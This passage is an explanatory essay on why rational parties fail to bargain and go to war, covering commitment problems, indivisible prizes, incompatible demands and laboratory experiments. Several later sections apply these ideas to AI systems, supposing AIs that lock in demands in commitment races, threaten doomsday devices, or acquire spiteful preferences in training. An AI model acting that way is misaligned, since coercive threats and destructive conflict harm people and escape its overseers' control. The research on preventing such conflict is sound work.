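So far A's strength has grown for reasons outside the negotiation. Sometimes the thing being bargained over is itself a source of strength, as territory often is. In 1939, Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns were reluctant to give them up, partly because they expected him to use the advantage to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

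*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) shows that parties to such disputes will usually make concessions, even though one concession leads to another. In the model, a side's chance of winning a war depends on how much land it held in the previous period. As long as that chance changes smoothly with the amount of land, A can always find a demand so small that B would rather give in than fight. Schelling called this salami tactics.

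Suppose A's chance of winning equals its share of the land, with the same δ and cost of war as before. Starting from an even division, A can take another 2 percent of the land every year. If land had no effect on strength, A could have taken 20 percent in the first year and then stopped. B concedes less at a time because each concession strengthens A, but it keeps conceding until A holds 80 percent. At that point a war is worth nothing to B, so it gives up the rest.

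If extra land improves the odds of victory only slightly, the border settles near the middle unless the two sides start out very unequal. If a little extra land improves the odds a lot, the larger side gradually absorbs the smaller one.

War becomes possible when a small concession would make the side receiving it suddenly much stronger. Suppose A holds 40 percent of the land but would win a war half the time. War would cost A 0.5 and B 2. A expects 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 from fighting and only 4 from the present border, so B must offer more land to avoid war. But the next strip contains a mountain ridge that would raise A's chance of winning to 0.7. However thin the strip, giving it up would leave B with at most 0.6 this year and a future worth 1 from next year on, for a total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5. Fighting now is worth 5 − 2 = 3 to B, so they go to war, although a permanent even split would have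 been worth 5 to each.

In Fearon's model, a jump of any size will lead to war if the parties are patient enough, because war causes a single fixed loss, which matters less the more they value an endless future. In Powell's model, war instead permanently destroys a share d of the prize. A jump of any size can still lead patient parties to war if the dissatisfied side sets the terms, but if the other side sets them, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), or 25 percentage points when war destroys a fifth of the prize. Powell considers such large jumps less plausible.

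### Prizes that cannot be divided

A prize that must go whole to one side looks like a different kind of obstacle. Fearon accepts that it could in principle cause a war, and gives the example of disputes over which prince should sit on the throne of Spain. But he thinks that side payments, linked issues or lotteries could usually solve the problem. Where the sides use none of these, he suspects that domestic politics rules out a compromise.

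Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is never a separate explanation. A war over an indivisible prize is itself a lottery, and a destructive one. Suppose A would win with probability 0.6 and the war would destroy a fifth of the prize's value. A then expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from fighting, and B expects 0.32. If they drew lots at the same odds, they would expect 0.6 and 0.4. Since drawing lots destroys nothing, both always prefer some lottery to war.

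It is difficult to make the loser honour the result. The loser of the draw gets nothing, but could still get an expected 0.48 (if it is A) or 0.32 (if it is B) by fighting, so it will start the war that the lottery was meant to replace. Powell compares this to two firms that choose arbitration because it is cheaper than going to court. If the loser can ignore the ruling and sue anyway, arbitration has little benefit.

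Other researchers give indivisibility a larger role. Ron Hassner argues that people often regard sacred places as impossible to share, and Stacie Goddard argues that whether land seems divisible depends on how the parties justify their claims to it. Powell replies that such beliefs may make states bargain harder, but that both sides would still prefer some lotteries to war. His argument assumes that the parties care only about who gets the prize and how much the fight destroys. A people who thought it honourable to fight for a holy city and shameful to draw lots for it might prefer war.

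### What the cases have in common

Powell finds the same mechanism behind first strikes, preventive wars and concessions that change the balance of power. In each case, power shifts so far and so fast that the side about to gain cannot credibly promise the other enough to keep it from fighting. Without a common mechanism, Powell writes, "commitment problem" would be little more than a label for these cases.

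Let MA and MB be what A and B could each secure by fighting now, and M′A what A could secure by fighting next year. Let V be the value of all the income from now on. Next year A will accept no less than M′A, so the most it can credibly leave for B is V − M′A. If even that, together with the whole of this year's prize, is worth less to B than MB, there is no way to keep the peace. Rearranged, the condition is

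δM′A − MA > V − (MA + MB).

The left side is the growth in what A can take by force, and the right side is what the two parties save by not fighting.

Powell's condition for war is stricter than Fearon's. In the earlier example, V is 10, MA is 2 and MB is 4, so peace saves 4. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.9, M′A is 7 and the left side is 0.9 × 7 − 2 = 4.3, which means war. If the chance rises only to 0.7, the left side is 2.5 and peace is possible. Fearon's model predicts war in that case because A sets the terms after its rise and keeps everything that peace saves. Powell's condition allows that A may settle for the least it would accept. With these numbers, if A's chance rises to between about 0.47 and 0.87, whether there is war depends on who can set the terms later.

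A first-strike advantage fits the pattern because a side that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to attack first. In the first example, this cuts the talking side's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.3, a shift of 0.4 that exceeds the 0.3 saved by peace. Giving up the mountain ridge causes a similar shift. Powell also finds this mechanism in other researchers' models of coups and civil wars.

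He adds a version in which the shift happens inside one of the states. Suppose a country has two factions, and whichever is in power keeps 80 percent of what the country has, leaving the rest to the other. The ruling faction has an even chance of staying in power if there is peace, but is certain to stay if it fights a foreign war and wins. Each side is equally likely to win the war, which would destroy a fifth of the prize. The ruling faction therefore expects 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 from the war. A peaceful settlement that gives the country a share x is worth only 0.5x to the faction, so it will insist on at least 64 percent, while the foreign state will concede no more than 60 percent.

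Both factions could do better by accepting the 60 percent and agreeing that the ruling faction would get 0.33 of the prize whoever held power. The other faction would get 0.27, rather than an expected 0.08 from the war. But if the other faction came to power, it would have no reason to keep the agreement. Powell's model shows how a commitment problem at home can lead to a war that benefits leaders at their citizens' expense.

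### When peace costs more than a fight

Powell also describes a commitment problem that needs no shift in power. Most models of war include the losses from fighting but leave out spending on armies. Suppose A and B each own half of everything, and each must spend 15 percent of the total every year to deter the other. That leaves each with 35 percent to live on. A war would destroy a fifth of the total for good, but the winner would take the rest and, with no rival, would not need an army. At even odds, each side expects 0.5 × 80 = 40 percent from fighting. If both care enough about the future, they will prefer a war now to a permanent armed peace. Disarming together would give each 50 percent, but each would then be tempted to rearm in secret and attack.

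President Eisenhower seems to have taken this kind of reasoning seriously in 1953, though the United States did not act on it. In a letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, he wrote that if the United States had to maintain its deterrent indefinitely, the cost might "drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the country might have to consider starting a war at the best moment it could choose. Powell notes that Eisenhower apparently expected deterrence to work but worried about paying for it.

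### Making the deals hold

The most direct remedy is an outsider who can punish whoever breaks the deal. The gunslingers need a sheriff, and the firms need a court that will uphold the arbitrator's ruling. States rarely have such an enforcer. The European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and others founded in 1951, had a High Authority that could fine its members but could not physically force them to obey.

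A rising state can instead give up part of its future strength. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) takes a standard two-period model in which both sides know everything, and lets states bargain over the weapons that would decide a war as well as over territory. He finds that war never occurs, however large the coming shift in power would have been. In the earlier example, B attacks because A's chance of winning is about to reach 0.7. If A gave up enough weapons to keep that chance at 0.46, B would accept a deal worth 4 and A would get the other 6, compared with only 2 from fighting. B wouldn't have to trust A, because A would no longer have the weapons.

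Chadefaux gives several historical examples. In the eighteenth century, France kept its navy at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers, which required destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. States have also created demilitarised zones and pulled troops back from borders, which makes it harder to strike first. But a withdrawal can be easy to undo. On 30 July 1914, the French prime minister ordered troops to stay ten kilometres from the German border, and General Joffre later reversed the order.

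He suspects that most such restraint goes unobserved, because states avoid building what would alarm their rivals. This might explain why wars to forestall an attack are so rare. The idea is also hard to test, since there would be no war either if the danger had never existed.

Chadefaux lists several reasons why the remedy may fail. Knowledge, training and morale are almost impossible to hand over, although he thinks that limiting the material they are used with often achieves the same thing. Some sources of strength come in large units, such as a country's first nuclear weapon, so the rising state may have to give up either too little or so much that it becomes the vulnerable side. Wealth can also buy weapons later, and China, for example, may be unwilling to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours.

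Slowing the shift can prevent war even if A ends up just as strong. Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.7 over five years, by six percentage points a year, instead of all at once. A can now keep the peace by giving B 94 percent of the prize in the first year, then 88, 82, 76 and 70 percent in the next four, and 10 percent a year after that. B's large early shares make up for its small later ones, so the whole arrangement is worth 4 to B, exactly as much as fighting at the start.

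A will agree to this only if it cares enough about the future. Chadefaux finds that war can return when the two sides differ in patience, and that the danger is greatest when a patient state is declining and an impatient one is rising. The declining state wants large concessions now to make up for what it will lose, and the rising state does not want to wait for its reward. He admits that it is hard to tell from outside how patient a government is.

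Finally, the parties can split a deal into small steps. A state that pays off an aggressor all at once has nothing left to withhold if the aggressor returns with a new threat. If it pays a little at a time, the aggressor has a reason to keep the peace until the next payment. Sonin (2008), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, finds that a continuous stream of payments works better than a lump sum. Such a stream can support a self-enforcing agreement even if the payments shift the balance of power, as long as each side values an extra dollar the same no matter how much it already has.

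Small concessions can avoid war and still leave the weaker side with nothing, as when B gradually loses its whole country in Fearon's model. They also require a prize that can be divided finely enough. If there is a smallest possible concession, a sufficiently patient B will refuse even that, because it would affect all future bargaining. If A would rather fight than accept the existing border, B's refusal leads to war.

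## Models of incompatible demands

Bargaining can fail even if both sides know each other's strength and costs and a court would enforce any agreement they signed. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and each binds itself to a demand of either 40 or 60 before seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each side gets what it demanded, but if both demand 60, neither gets anything.

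A side that demands 40 is sure of getting it, while a side that demands 60 gets it only if the other demands 40. If r is the probability that the other side demands 40, demanding 60 yields 60r on average, which is more than 40 when r exceeds two thirds. Suppose A and B each believe r is 70 percent. Each expects an average of 42 from demanding 60, so both demand 60 and cannot agree.

The game has two good equilibria. In each, one side demands 60 and the other can do no better than demand 40. In a third equilibrium, each side chooses at random and demands 40 two thirds of the time. Both then demand 60 and clash in one case in nine, and each side gets 40 on average. The rules don't determine which equilibrium the parties will play. Game theorists often study the same difficulty in Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

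### Whether the clash is a mistake

A and B both guessed wrong, but they may have reasoned well. If 70 percent of the people A has bargained with asked for 40, demanding 60 was A's better choice, and B may have had the same experience.

Even if each party knew that the other was rational, they could still make incompatible demands. A can expect B to ask for 40 because A thinks B expects A to ask for 60. B can reason the same way with the roles reversed, and both expectations are consistent with a rational opponent.

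Knowing each other's beliefs would help them. If A learned that B was 70 percent sure of getting its way, A would realise that B was about to demand 60 and would ask for 40 instead. But they can't find this out just by asking. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that a player in Chicken has reason to claim that it expects the other to swerve, whatever it really thinks.

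There is a better argument that the beliefs are mistaken. If A thinks that B is in the same position, has the same evidence and reasons in the same way, A should expect B to reach the same decision. A cannot then reasonably demand 60 while being 70 percent sure that B will ask for 40. Overlooking this would be an irrational obstacle. But the argument works only if the parties are alike and know it. Two governments with different histories may have different evidence about each other or have started from different beliefs. In that case, even perfect reasoning would not have led them to agree, and the obstacle is structural.

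### The advantage of committing first

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling explained why a party might deliberately limit its own choices. In one example, a house buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he loses $5,000 if he pays more. The seller then has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling saw that if both sides can commit themselves this way, the result may be a stalemate.

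Vincent Crawford turned the idea into a formal model in 1982. In it, a party that tries to commit itself does not yet know how hard it will be to back down, so the attempt may not hold. In a simplified version, A and B are dividing 100, and each can try to bind itself to a demand of 90. Each attempt succeeds half the time. If only one succeeds, that side gets 90 and the other accepts 10. If neither succeeds, they split the 100 equally, and if both succeed, neither side gets anything.

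If neither side tries, each gets 50. If both try, each expects

0.25 × 90 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.25 × 0 = 37.5.

But each side does better by trying, whatever the other does. Trying yields 37.5 instead of 30 against an opponent who tries, and 70 instead of 50 against one who doesn't. So both try, and a quarter of the time they lose everything. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and neither side is mistaken about what the other will do.

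When commitments are certain to hold, each side wants to commit first, which creates a commitment race. In the game with demands of 40 and 60, a side that visibly binds itself to 60 before the other moves can expect the other to settle for 40. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in a research agenda published in April 2026. Two AIs can each build a successor that will insist on 60 percent of some resource, but each takes time to verify what the other has built, so both may lock in their demands before either learns of the other's.

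An AI could instead promise to drop its demand if the other had made an incompatible one. But the other could then safely demand 60 percent, knowing that its opponent would give way. An AI that foresees this may prefer to make its demand unconditional.

The Effective Altruism Foundation's 2019 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, describes a more careful commitment. Each side binds itself to carry out its threat only if the other refuses a particular split, one that gives both more than they would expect from playing Chicken. In the game above, any split that gives each side more than 40 would qualify. But if A has 55–45 in mind and B has 50–50, they will still clash. The agenda acknowledges that this makes the method brittle.

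### Different standards of fairness

Parties who ask only for what is fair may still clash, because they may disagree about what is fair. Suppose one deal pays A 9 and B 3, and another pays each of them 5. The first has the larger total, 12 instead of 10. The second is equal and gives more to whichever side does worse. A third standard, from the mathematician John Nash, is to maximise the product of the two gains. By that standard 9–3 beats 5–5, because 27 is more than 25, but a lottery with a five in eight chance of 9–3 and otherwise 5–5 is better than either.

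Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this normative disagreement. A can sincerely insist on the larger total while B sincerely insists on equality, even if each knows exactly what the deals are worth to the other. (People also tend to favour the standard that suits them, as laboratory experiments show.)

Fairness still rules out some demands. If one deal gives the parties 15 and 10 and another gives them 1 and 11, no standard that treats the parties alike favours the second. If two deals are mirror images, such as 3–2 and 2–3, every such standard accepts a fair coin toss between them. But these standards can disagree about lopsided choices, such as 9–3 or 5–5.

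Stastny and colleagues trained simple AI agents separately and then paired them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where there is one obvious way to cooperate, the agents cooperated even with partners they had not trained with. They did much worse in asymmetric games when they and their partners followed different standards.

In one such game, two agents collected coins on a grid. They earned the highest total by always collecting shared coins together, but this benefited one agent more than the other. By the standard of equality, the agent that benefited less should sometimes take a coin for itself. An agent trained to maximise the total could mistake this for cheating and punish it. One pairing of a total-maximiser with an equality-seeker scored 0.12 on a scale from 0, where cooperation failed completely, to 1, the best result by either standard. When they swapped roles, the score was 0.92,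 probably because each now followed the standard that favoured the other.

Agents that could switch standards did better. In the pairing that scored 0.12, letting the equality-seeker accept either standard raised the score to 0.69, and letting the total-maximiser do so raised it to 0.91. But a flexible agent paired with a rigid one ends up following the rigid one's standard. Each side would therefore prefer the other to be flexible, so the original conflict over standards remains.

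### A fuller list of rational causes

Fearon's explanations of war leave out clashes of this kind because he assumes that parties will find an efficient equilibrium if there is one. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) drop that assumption. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a human's.) They assume only that each party maximises its expected utility, meaning that it does whatever it believes will serve its goals best on average. They find six ways such parties can end up with an outcome that they all like less than another possible one.

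Four of these can happen even when the parties predict each other's strategies correctly:

- They have private information and cannot or will not disclose it.
- They cannot bind themselves to a peaceful deal.
- The prize is indivisible, and they have no way to draw lots for it.
- They play a bad equilibrium although a better one is available, like hunters who all chase rabbits because each expects the others to.

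The other two require a wrong prediction:

- Each party plays its part in some good outcome, but the parts do not fit together, as with two demands of 60.
- A party avoids every cooperative strategy because it fears that the other will punish cooperation.

Clifton and colleagues argue by elimination that the list is complete. They start with parties who know everything about each other. An existing theorem shows that if such parties can draw lots and make binding promises conditional on each other's promises, any feasible outcome that gives each party more than it could secure alone can be reached in equilibrium. So if all their equilibria are wasteful, they must lack one of these abilities. If the parties have secrets, being able to disclose them conditionally would again make an efficient equilibrium possible, so secrets cause failure only where the parties can't do this.

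The remaining parties have a good equilibrium available but don't play it. Either they predict each other correctly and play a bad equilibrium, or at least one of them predicts wrongly. If someone predicts wrongly, either every party's strategy could have led to a good outcome against some opponent, or at least one party's strategy could not have done so against any opponent.

The argument is informal, and it does not obviously cover parties who have no secrets but start from different beliefs about who would win a war. It also treats indivisible prizes inconsistently. The full list includes them as a cause of inefficient conflict, but according to a footnote, conflict over such a prize is not inefficient for rational parties. Powell would count these cases as commitment problems. Clifton and colleagues dismiss bad equilibria and the fear of punishment as implausible, although groups of people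 can stay in a bad equilibrium for a long time because everyone expects it to continue.

A complete list would not show how common each cause is. Several can also operate at once, so finding one in a real conflict does not rule out the others.

### Preferences that shrink the bargaining range

Agreement is harder when each party also wants the other to get less. In Fearon's example, two parties can divide $100 or fight, with an expected result of $30 each. If each also gains 50 cents' worth of satisfaction from every dollar the other doesn't get, each needs at least about $43 to accept a deal, so the bargaining range shrinks from $30–$70 to about $43–$57. If each cares as much about the other's loss as about its own gain, each needs at least $50, and no division would leave both more satisfied than fighting would.

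Clifton and colleagues also consider unforgiving parties, who would rather punish an opponent indefinitely than accept anything less than their preferred settlement. If two such parties prefer different settlements, they behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither chose to commit. They deadlock because no settlement would suit them both better than fighting.

They think such extreme preferences are unlikely, but milder ones also matter, because a narrower range makes the other obstacles more harmful.

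AI systems could acquire these preferences in training. If developers select the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can benefit from harming an opponent even when this lowers its own score. A system that learns from human behaviour could also misread it. For example, a negotiator may act on the false belief that one side's gain is the other's loss, and the system may mistake this for spite. These are hypotheses about training, not findings about existing systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk now has a separate research programme on spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness in language models.

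### Why very capable AI systems might still fight

Advanced AI systems might be much better than people at making credible promises and proving facts about themselves. They could let others inspect copies of them, or jointly build a successor designed to carry out a treaty. Clifton and colleagues give several reasons why these abilities may not be enough to secure agreement.

AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can redesign themselves or examine each other's inner workings. Even if they can build more transparent successors, the work may be slow, and a system that stops to do it could fall behind its rivals. Some facts may also be too complex to prove. If the only way to learn how willing a system is to fight is to simulate it in a great many situations, checking may never be practical for the other side.

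Even systems that can make perfectly credible promises can still make incompatible ones, because each may have to bind itself before it knows what the other has done. Clifton and colleagues add that a small improvement in credibility could make matters worse by encouraging parties to make more threats. They mention unpublished modelling that supports this, but the argument is otherwise theoretical.

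### Fallbacks and their side effects

Clifton and colleagues suggest making commitments in layers. If the parties' first demands are incompatible, a second round of bargaining begins, and if that fails, a third.

A fallback makes a clash less costly, but it can also make one more likely. Suppose that two demands of 60 now lead to a second round in which each side gets 35 instead of nothing. Demanding 60 is then worthwhile if

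60r + 35(1 − r) > 40,

which is true whenever r exceeds one fifth. Before, r had to exceed two thirds. In the equilibrium where both sides choose at random, they now clash 64 percent of the time instead of 11 percent, and each still expects 40. The fallback helps two parties who would have clashed anyway, but in this equilibrium the extra clashes cancel out the whole benefit.

### Safe Pareto improvements

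A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is safe if the parties can be sure of this without predicting how they would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates this with two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to claim it. By default, both countries raise armies, because an armed country could invade an unarmed one. If both claim the desert, they fight a devastating war.

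The two governments can instead tell their commissions to raise no army and to treat a double claim as if it were as bad as war. The payoffs are as follows, with the first country's listed first.

| Choices | Result with armies | Result without armies | Values the commissions must use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claim | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only the first claims | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second claims | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
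| Neither claims | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that each country now gets 1 instead of −3 if the commissions would have started a war. Each government's instruction takes effect only if the other government gives the same one, since otherwise an armed country could take advantage of an unarmed one.

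The countries might not have accepted a fixed compromise. If each expects the other to back down, each expects a payoff of 2 and will refuse an agreement that gives it 1. But both can accept a change that affects only the case in which neither backs down.

This relies on the commissions playing games with the same structure in the same way. Human officials who know that no war can follow might be bolder, whatever their instructions, and a government might appoint a more aggressive commission for the same reason. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore looks for arrangements in which a party's demand stays the same whether or not its opponent takes part. In its example, one AI demands 50 percent of influence over a successor's values, and another demands 80 percent and threatens to set off a doomsday device. They keep these demands but agree that if neither gives way, they will struggle for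 control without the device. How strictly a party's demands must be independent of the arrangement is still an open question.

Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. An AI's designers give it an additional goal that they don't care about, and the AI takes threats against this goal as seriously as threats against what they value. If the new goal is slightly easier to threaten, a rational threatener will target it instead, and nobody loses much if the threat is carried out. The threatener must believe that the AI will respond this way, which may be hard to prove.

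In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask whether parties would choose such arrangements for themselves. The parties again act through computer programs that can read each other. If their usual demands clash, the programs look for a better outcome that both accept. Under certain assumptions, the parties are willing to use programs that guarantee each of them at least what it would get from its least favourite efficient deal. In the game with demands of 40 and 60, this guarantee is 40 each, so a clash would waste 20 instead of 100. A party can safely offer this much because its opponent gains no more from a clash than from giving in.

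The guarantee depends on which deals are possible. If the parties could demand anything from 0 to 100, the guarantee would be worth 0 and would help only if a clash were worse than getting nothing. The result also assumes that no party expects to be punished for being willing to renegotiate. The Center's agenda questions this assumption, and notes that one version of the program offers its fallback too freely, which encourages others to exploit it.

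Sauerberg and Oesterheld add outsiders who are willing to bet. In their version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver a payoff of −9, and every other outcome gives the two drivers a combined payoff of 6. The drivers agree that if both refuse to swerve, they will avoid the crash but pay 24 to an outsider, so each still ends up with −9. An outsider who thinks this has a one in 36 chance of happening should pay up to two thirds of a unit for the right to the money. The drivers share that payment whatever happens, so their incentives to swerve stay the same.

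A dispute may have several safe improvements, and the parties may disagree about which to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested different methods on random two-player games of seven sizes, with 50,000 games of each size. Letting the players pay each other made safe improvements available much more often. It also tended to make choosing among them harder, because the players could use payments to shift the gains from one to the other.

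## Laboratory experiments with people and AI agents

In theory, hidden information, unenforceable promises and incompatible demands could stop even perfect reasoners from agreeing. Real bargainers also make mistakes, get angry and sometimes trust each other without good reason. In a laboratory, researchers can add or remove one obstacle at a time and measure how often people fail to agree. They now run similar experiments with AI agents, programs that use a language model to make decisions.

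### Fighting over a shift in power

The political scientist Kai Quek tested two structural obstacles in *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017). Seventy students played a game in which two players could divide a prize of 10 or fight over it. The players' power started equal, at 5–5, then shifted to 7–3. As in the shifting-power model, the player about to become weaker had a reason to fight early unless the other could credibly promise a good share later. In some games such promises were binding, and in others the stronger player could break them. Separately, Quek varied whether the costs of fighting were known or hidden.

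Fights broke out in 59 percent of games without enforcement and 20 percent of games with it. Hiding the costs made almost no difference to how often fights broke out (39 percent of games in one condition and 40 percent in the other). Players who gained power broke their promises 93 percent of the time.

If the coming shift is large enough compared with the costs of fighting, the model predicts a fight in every game without enforcement. It predicts no fights with enforcement and known costs. The students did fight more often without enforcement, but the difference was 39 percentage points instead of the predicted 100.

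Players kept the peace in 41 percent of the games without enforcement. Given how often the stronger players broke their word, many players who trusted them would probably have done better by fighting. Their trust still made the two players better off in total, because they avoided a fight. A mistake can therefore prevent a bargaining failure that correct reasoning would have caused.

The fights under enforcement are harder to explain. Binding promises had removed the commitment problem, and hidden costs cannot explain much, since hiding them hardly changed the overall rate of fighting. Some players may have misunderstood the game or asked for too much, and practice might correct both errors. Others may have made no mistake and preferred a fight to a share they found insulting.

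Quek also switched the conditions partway through a session, so the same students played under different rules. If fighting changed after the switch, it could not be because one group happened to contain more aggressive people. However, a student who had just seen several promises broken might keep fighting out of habit for a while after promises became binding, which may account for some of the 20 percent.

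In an extension of the experiment where both players moved at the same time, they fought in 73 percent of games without enforcement and 8 percent with it, which is much closer to the model's prediction. So the rate of unexplained fights under enforcement seems to depend on the details of the game, and 20 percent should not be read as a general rate of human error.

Quek's test of hidden information was narrow because it hid only the costs of fighting, and players can also be unsure of each other's strength. Uncertainty about costs matters only if it makes a high demand worth the risk. In the earlier dispute over a prize of 100, a fight cost tough B 10 and weak B 40, and A gained from demanding more whenever B was more likely weak than tough. If a fight cost weak B only 15, weak B would insist on 35, so A could demand at most 65. Demanding 65 is better than the safe demand of 60 only if the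 chance that B is weak exceeds 86 percent. Quek found that one kind of uncertainty made little difference in a game where power was also shifting, which is too narrow a result to show that private information rarely causes fights.

### Hidden sums and longer futures

Hidden information had a clearer effect in an earlier experiment, reported in *An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information* by Robert Forsythe, John Kennan and Barry Sopher (1991). Two players bargained over a sum of money that could be large or small. One player knew which it was, and the other knew only the odds. If they failed to agree, neither got anything.

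The uninformed player again faces a trade-off between risk and return. If the sum is equally likely to be $10 or $2, insisting on $5 earns $2.50 on average, which is more than the $1 the player could safely ask for, but bargaining fails whenever the sum is $2. If the sums were $10 and $8, asking for a safe $4 would be better. The theory therefore predicts that bargaining fails only if the large sum multiplied by its probability exceeds the small sum, and the actual sum turns out to be the small one.

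Forsythe and his colleagues found that pairs failed to agree more often in the games where the theory predicted failures. Some pairs also failed to agree in games where it predicted none, so hidden information was not the only obstacle.

Dustin Tingley (2011) tested the claim that a longer future can make commitment problems worse. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, players divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed, and Tingley varied the probability that the game would continue. A higher probability led to more wasteful outcomes, as the model predicted, even though it helps people cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player who expects the game to continue has more to lose from becoming weak, and so has more reason to fight before that happens.

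### Two readings of the same case

Other experiments remove most of the structural obstacles and look at what people still get wrong. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, used a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One participant played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew that they had the same information. Before bargaining, each privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for a close guess.

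The two sides then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, up to $25,000. If they never settled, the defendant had to pay the judge's actual award of $30,560.

In these experiments, plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. Since both sides had the same papers, private information about the case cannot explain the difference. Psychologists call this a self-serving bias, a tendency to judge evidence or fairness in one's own favour.

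A modest difference in expectations can prevent a deal. Suppose the plaintiff expects an award of $40,000 and the defendant expects $18,000. At the start, settling would save each side $25,000 in fees, so the plaintiff should accept anything above $15,000 and the defendant should pay up to $43,000. But each may hold out for a better price. By the fourth round, each has spent $15,000 and can save only the remaining $10,000. The plaintiff now wants at least $30,000, and the defendant will pay no more than $28,000.

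People with more biased guesses were less likely to settle, but this alone does not prove that the bias caused the failures. Quarrelsome people, for instance, might be both more biased and worse at settling. To test whether bias was the cause, Babcock and her colleagues varied when players learned their roles. Among pairs who knew their roles before reading the case, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of pairs who learned their roles only after reading it and guessing the award. The facts, fees and possible deals were the same in both conditions, so the difference is good evidence of an irrational obstacle. It also suggests that the bias arises while people are taking in the facts of the case.

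Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, found a remedy using the same method. They had 49 pairs of business students negotiate the case for points towards their course grades. Half of the pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the two sides' guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
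| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The instructions also told these students that plaintiffs usually expect too much and defendants too little, so the list may not explain the whole result. But in earlier research, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

More information can make the bias worse. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), people negotiated under the threat of a costly strike. The more their ideas of a fair result favoured their own side, the longer the strikes lasted, and background information about the dispute increased this bias. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, trace the bias to selective evaluation of information, so additional information gives each side more favourable evidence to select.

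### Low offers and last-minute deals

People also turn down deals that would leave them richer. In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze introduced in 1982, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money. The other player, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal, and if they reject it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. But proposers usually offer 40 to 50 percent, and responders reject offers below 20 percent about half the time.

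A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 may understand the game perfectly, although such rejections are often taken as proof of irrationality. In Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, Loewenstein explains that people will often take a loss rather than accept a payoff they consider unfair. If the responder has that preference, rejecting the offer is rational. The result is still a bargaining failure, because both players would have preferred an even split to getting nothing.

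The proposer may have made the mistake instead. If half of all responders reject $2 and nobody rejects $4, offering $2 earns the proposer $4 on average, while offering $4 earns $6. But the proposer does not know the responder's minimum, and a low offer could be a reasonable gamble if fewer responders rejected it. A single rejection can therefore come from a preference for fairness, an error by the proposer, or private information about what the responder will accept.

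In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining*, Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker (1988) found that many pairs reached agreement only in the last seconds before the deadline. If waiting is free, this need not be a mistake, because each side may hope that the other will give in first. But pairs who wait that long can easily miss the deadline. In the lawsuit experiment, where waiting cost money, even pairs who settled late lost some of what they were dividing.

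### The limits of small stakes

In the 1995 lawsuit experiment, $10,000 of the disputed money was worth $1 to the players, so the judge's award came to about $3. Autor's lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006) list three reasons for caution: participants are inexperienced, the stakes are low, and participants may do what they think the experimenter wants. Babcock and her colleagues reply that experienced negotiators and trial lawyers also show signs of the bias. They acknowledge that their game left out much of real litigation, such as lawyers with their own interests and defendants who worry about setting a precedent.

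Higher stakes could change behaviour in either direction. A government has advisers and months to think, which may reduce careless mistakes, but its leader may also be frightened or have a public to satisfy. The students in Quek's game did not risk losing a country, so it cannot show how people behave when defeat might be permanent. Enforcement in the game was also perfect and free, so it can show how much a reliable enforcer would help, but not whether states could find one.

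The percentages depend on numbers the experimenters chose. If Quek had made fighting more expensive or the shift in power smaller, the model would predict fewer fights. There is therefore no reason to expect 59 percent of real disputes of this kind to end in war. Comparisons between conditions are more informative than the rates. The finding that enforcement reduces fighting is more likely to hold outside the laboratory than the finding that it cuts the number of fights by two thirds.

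### AI agents that foresee a bad deal

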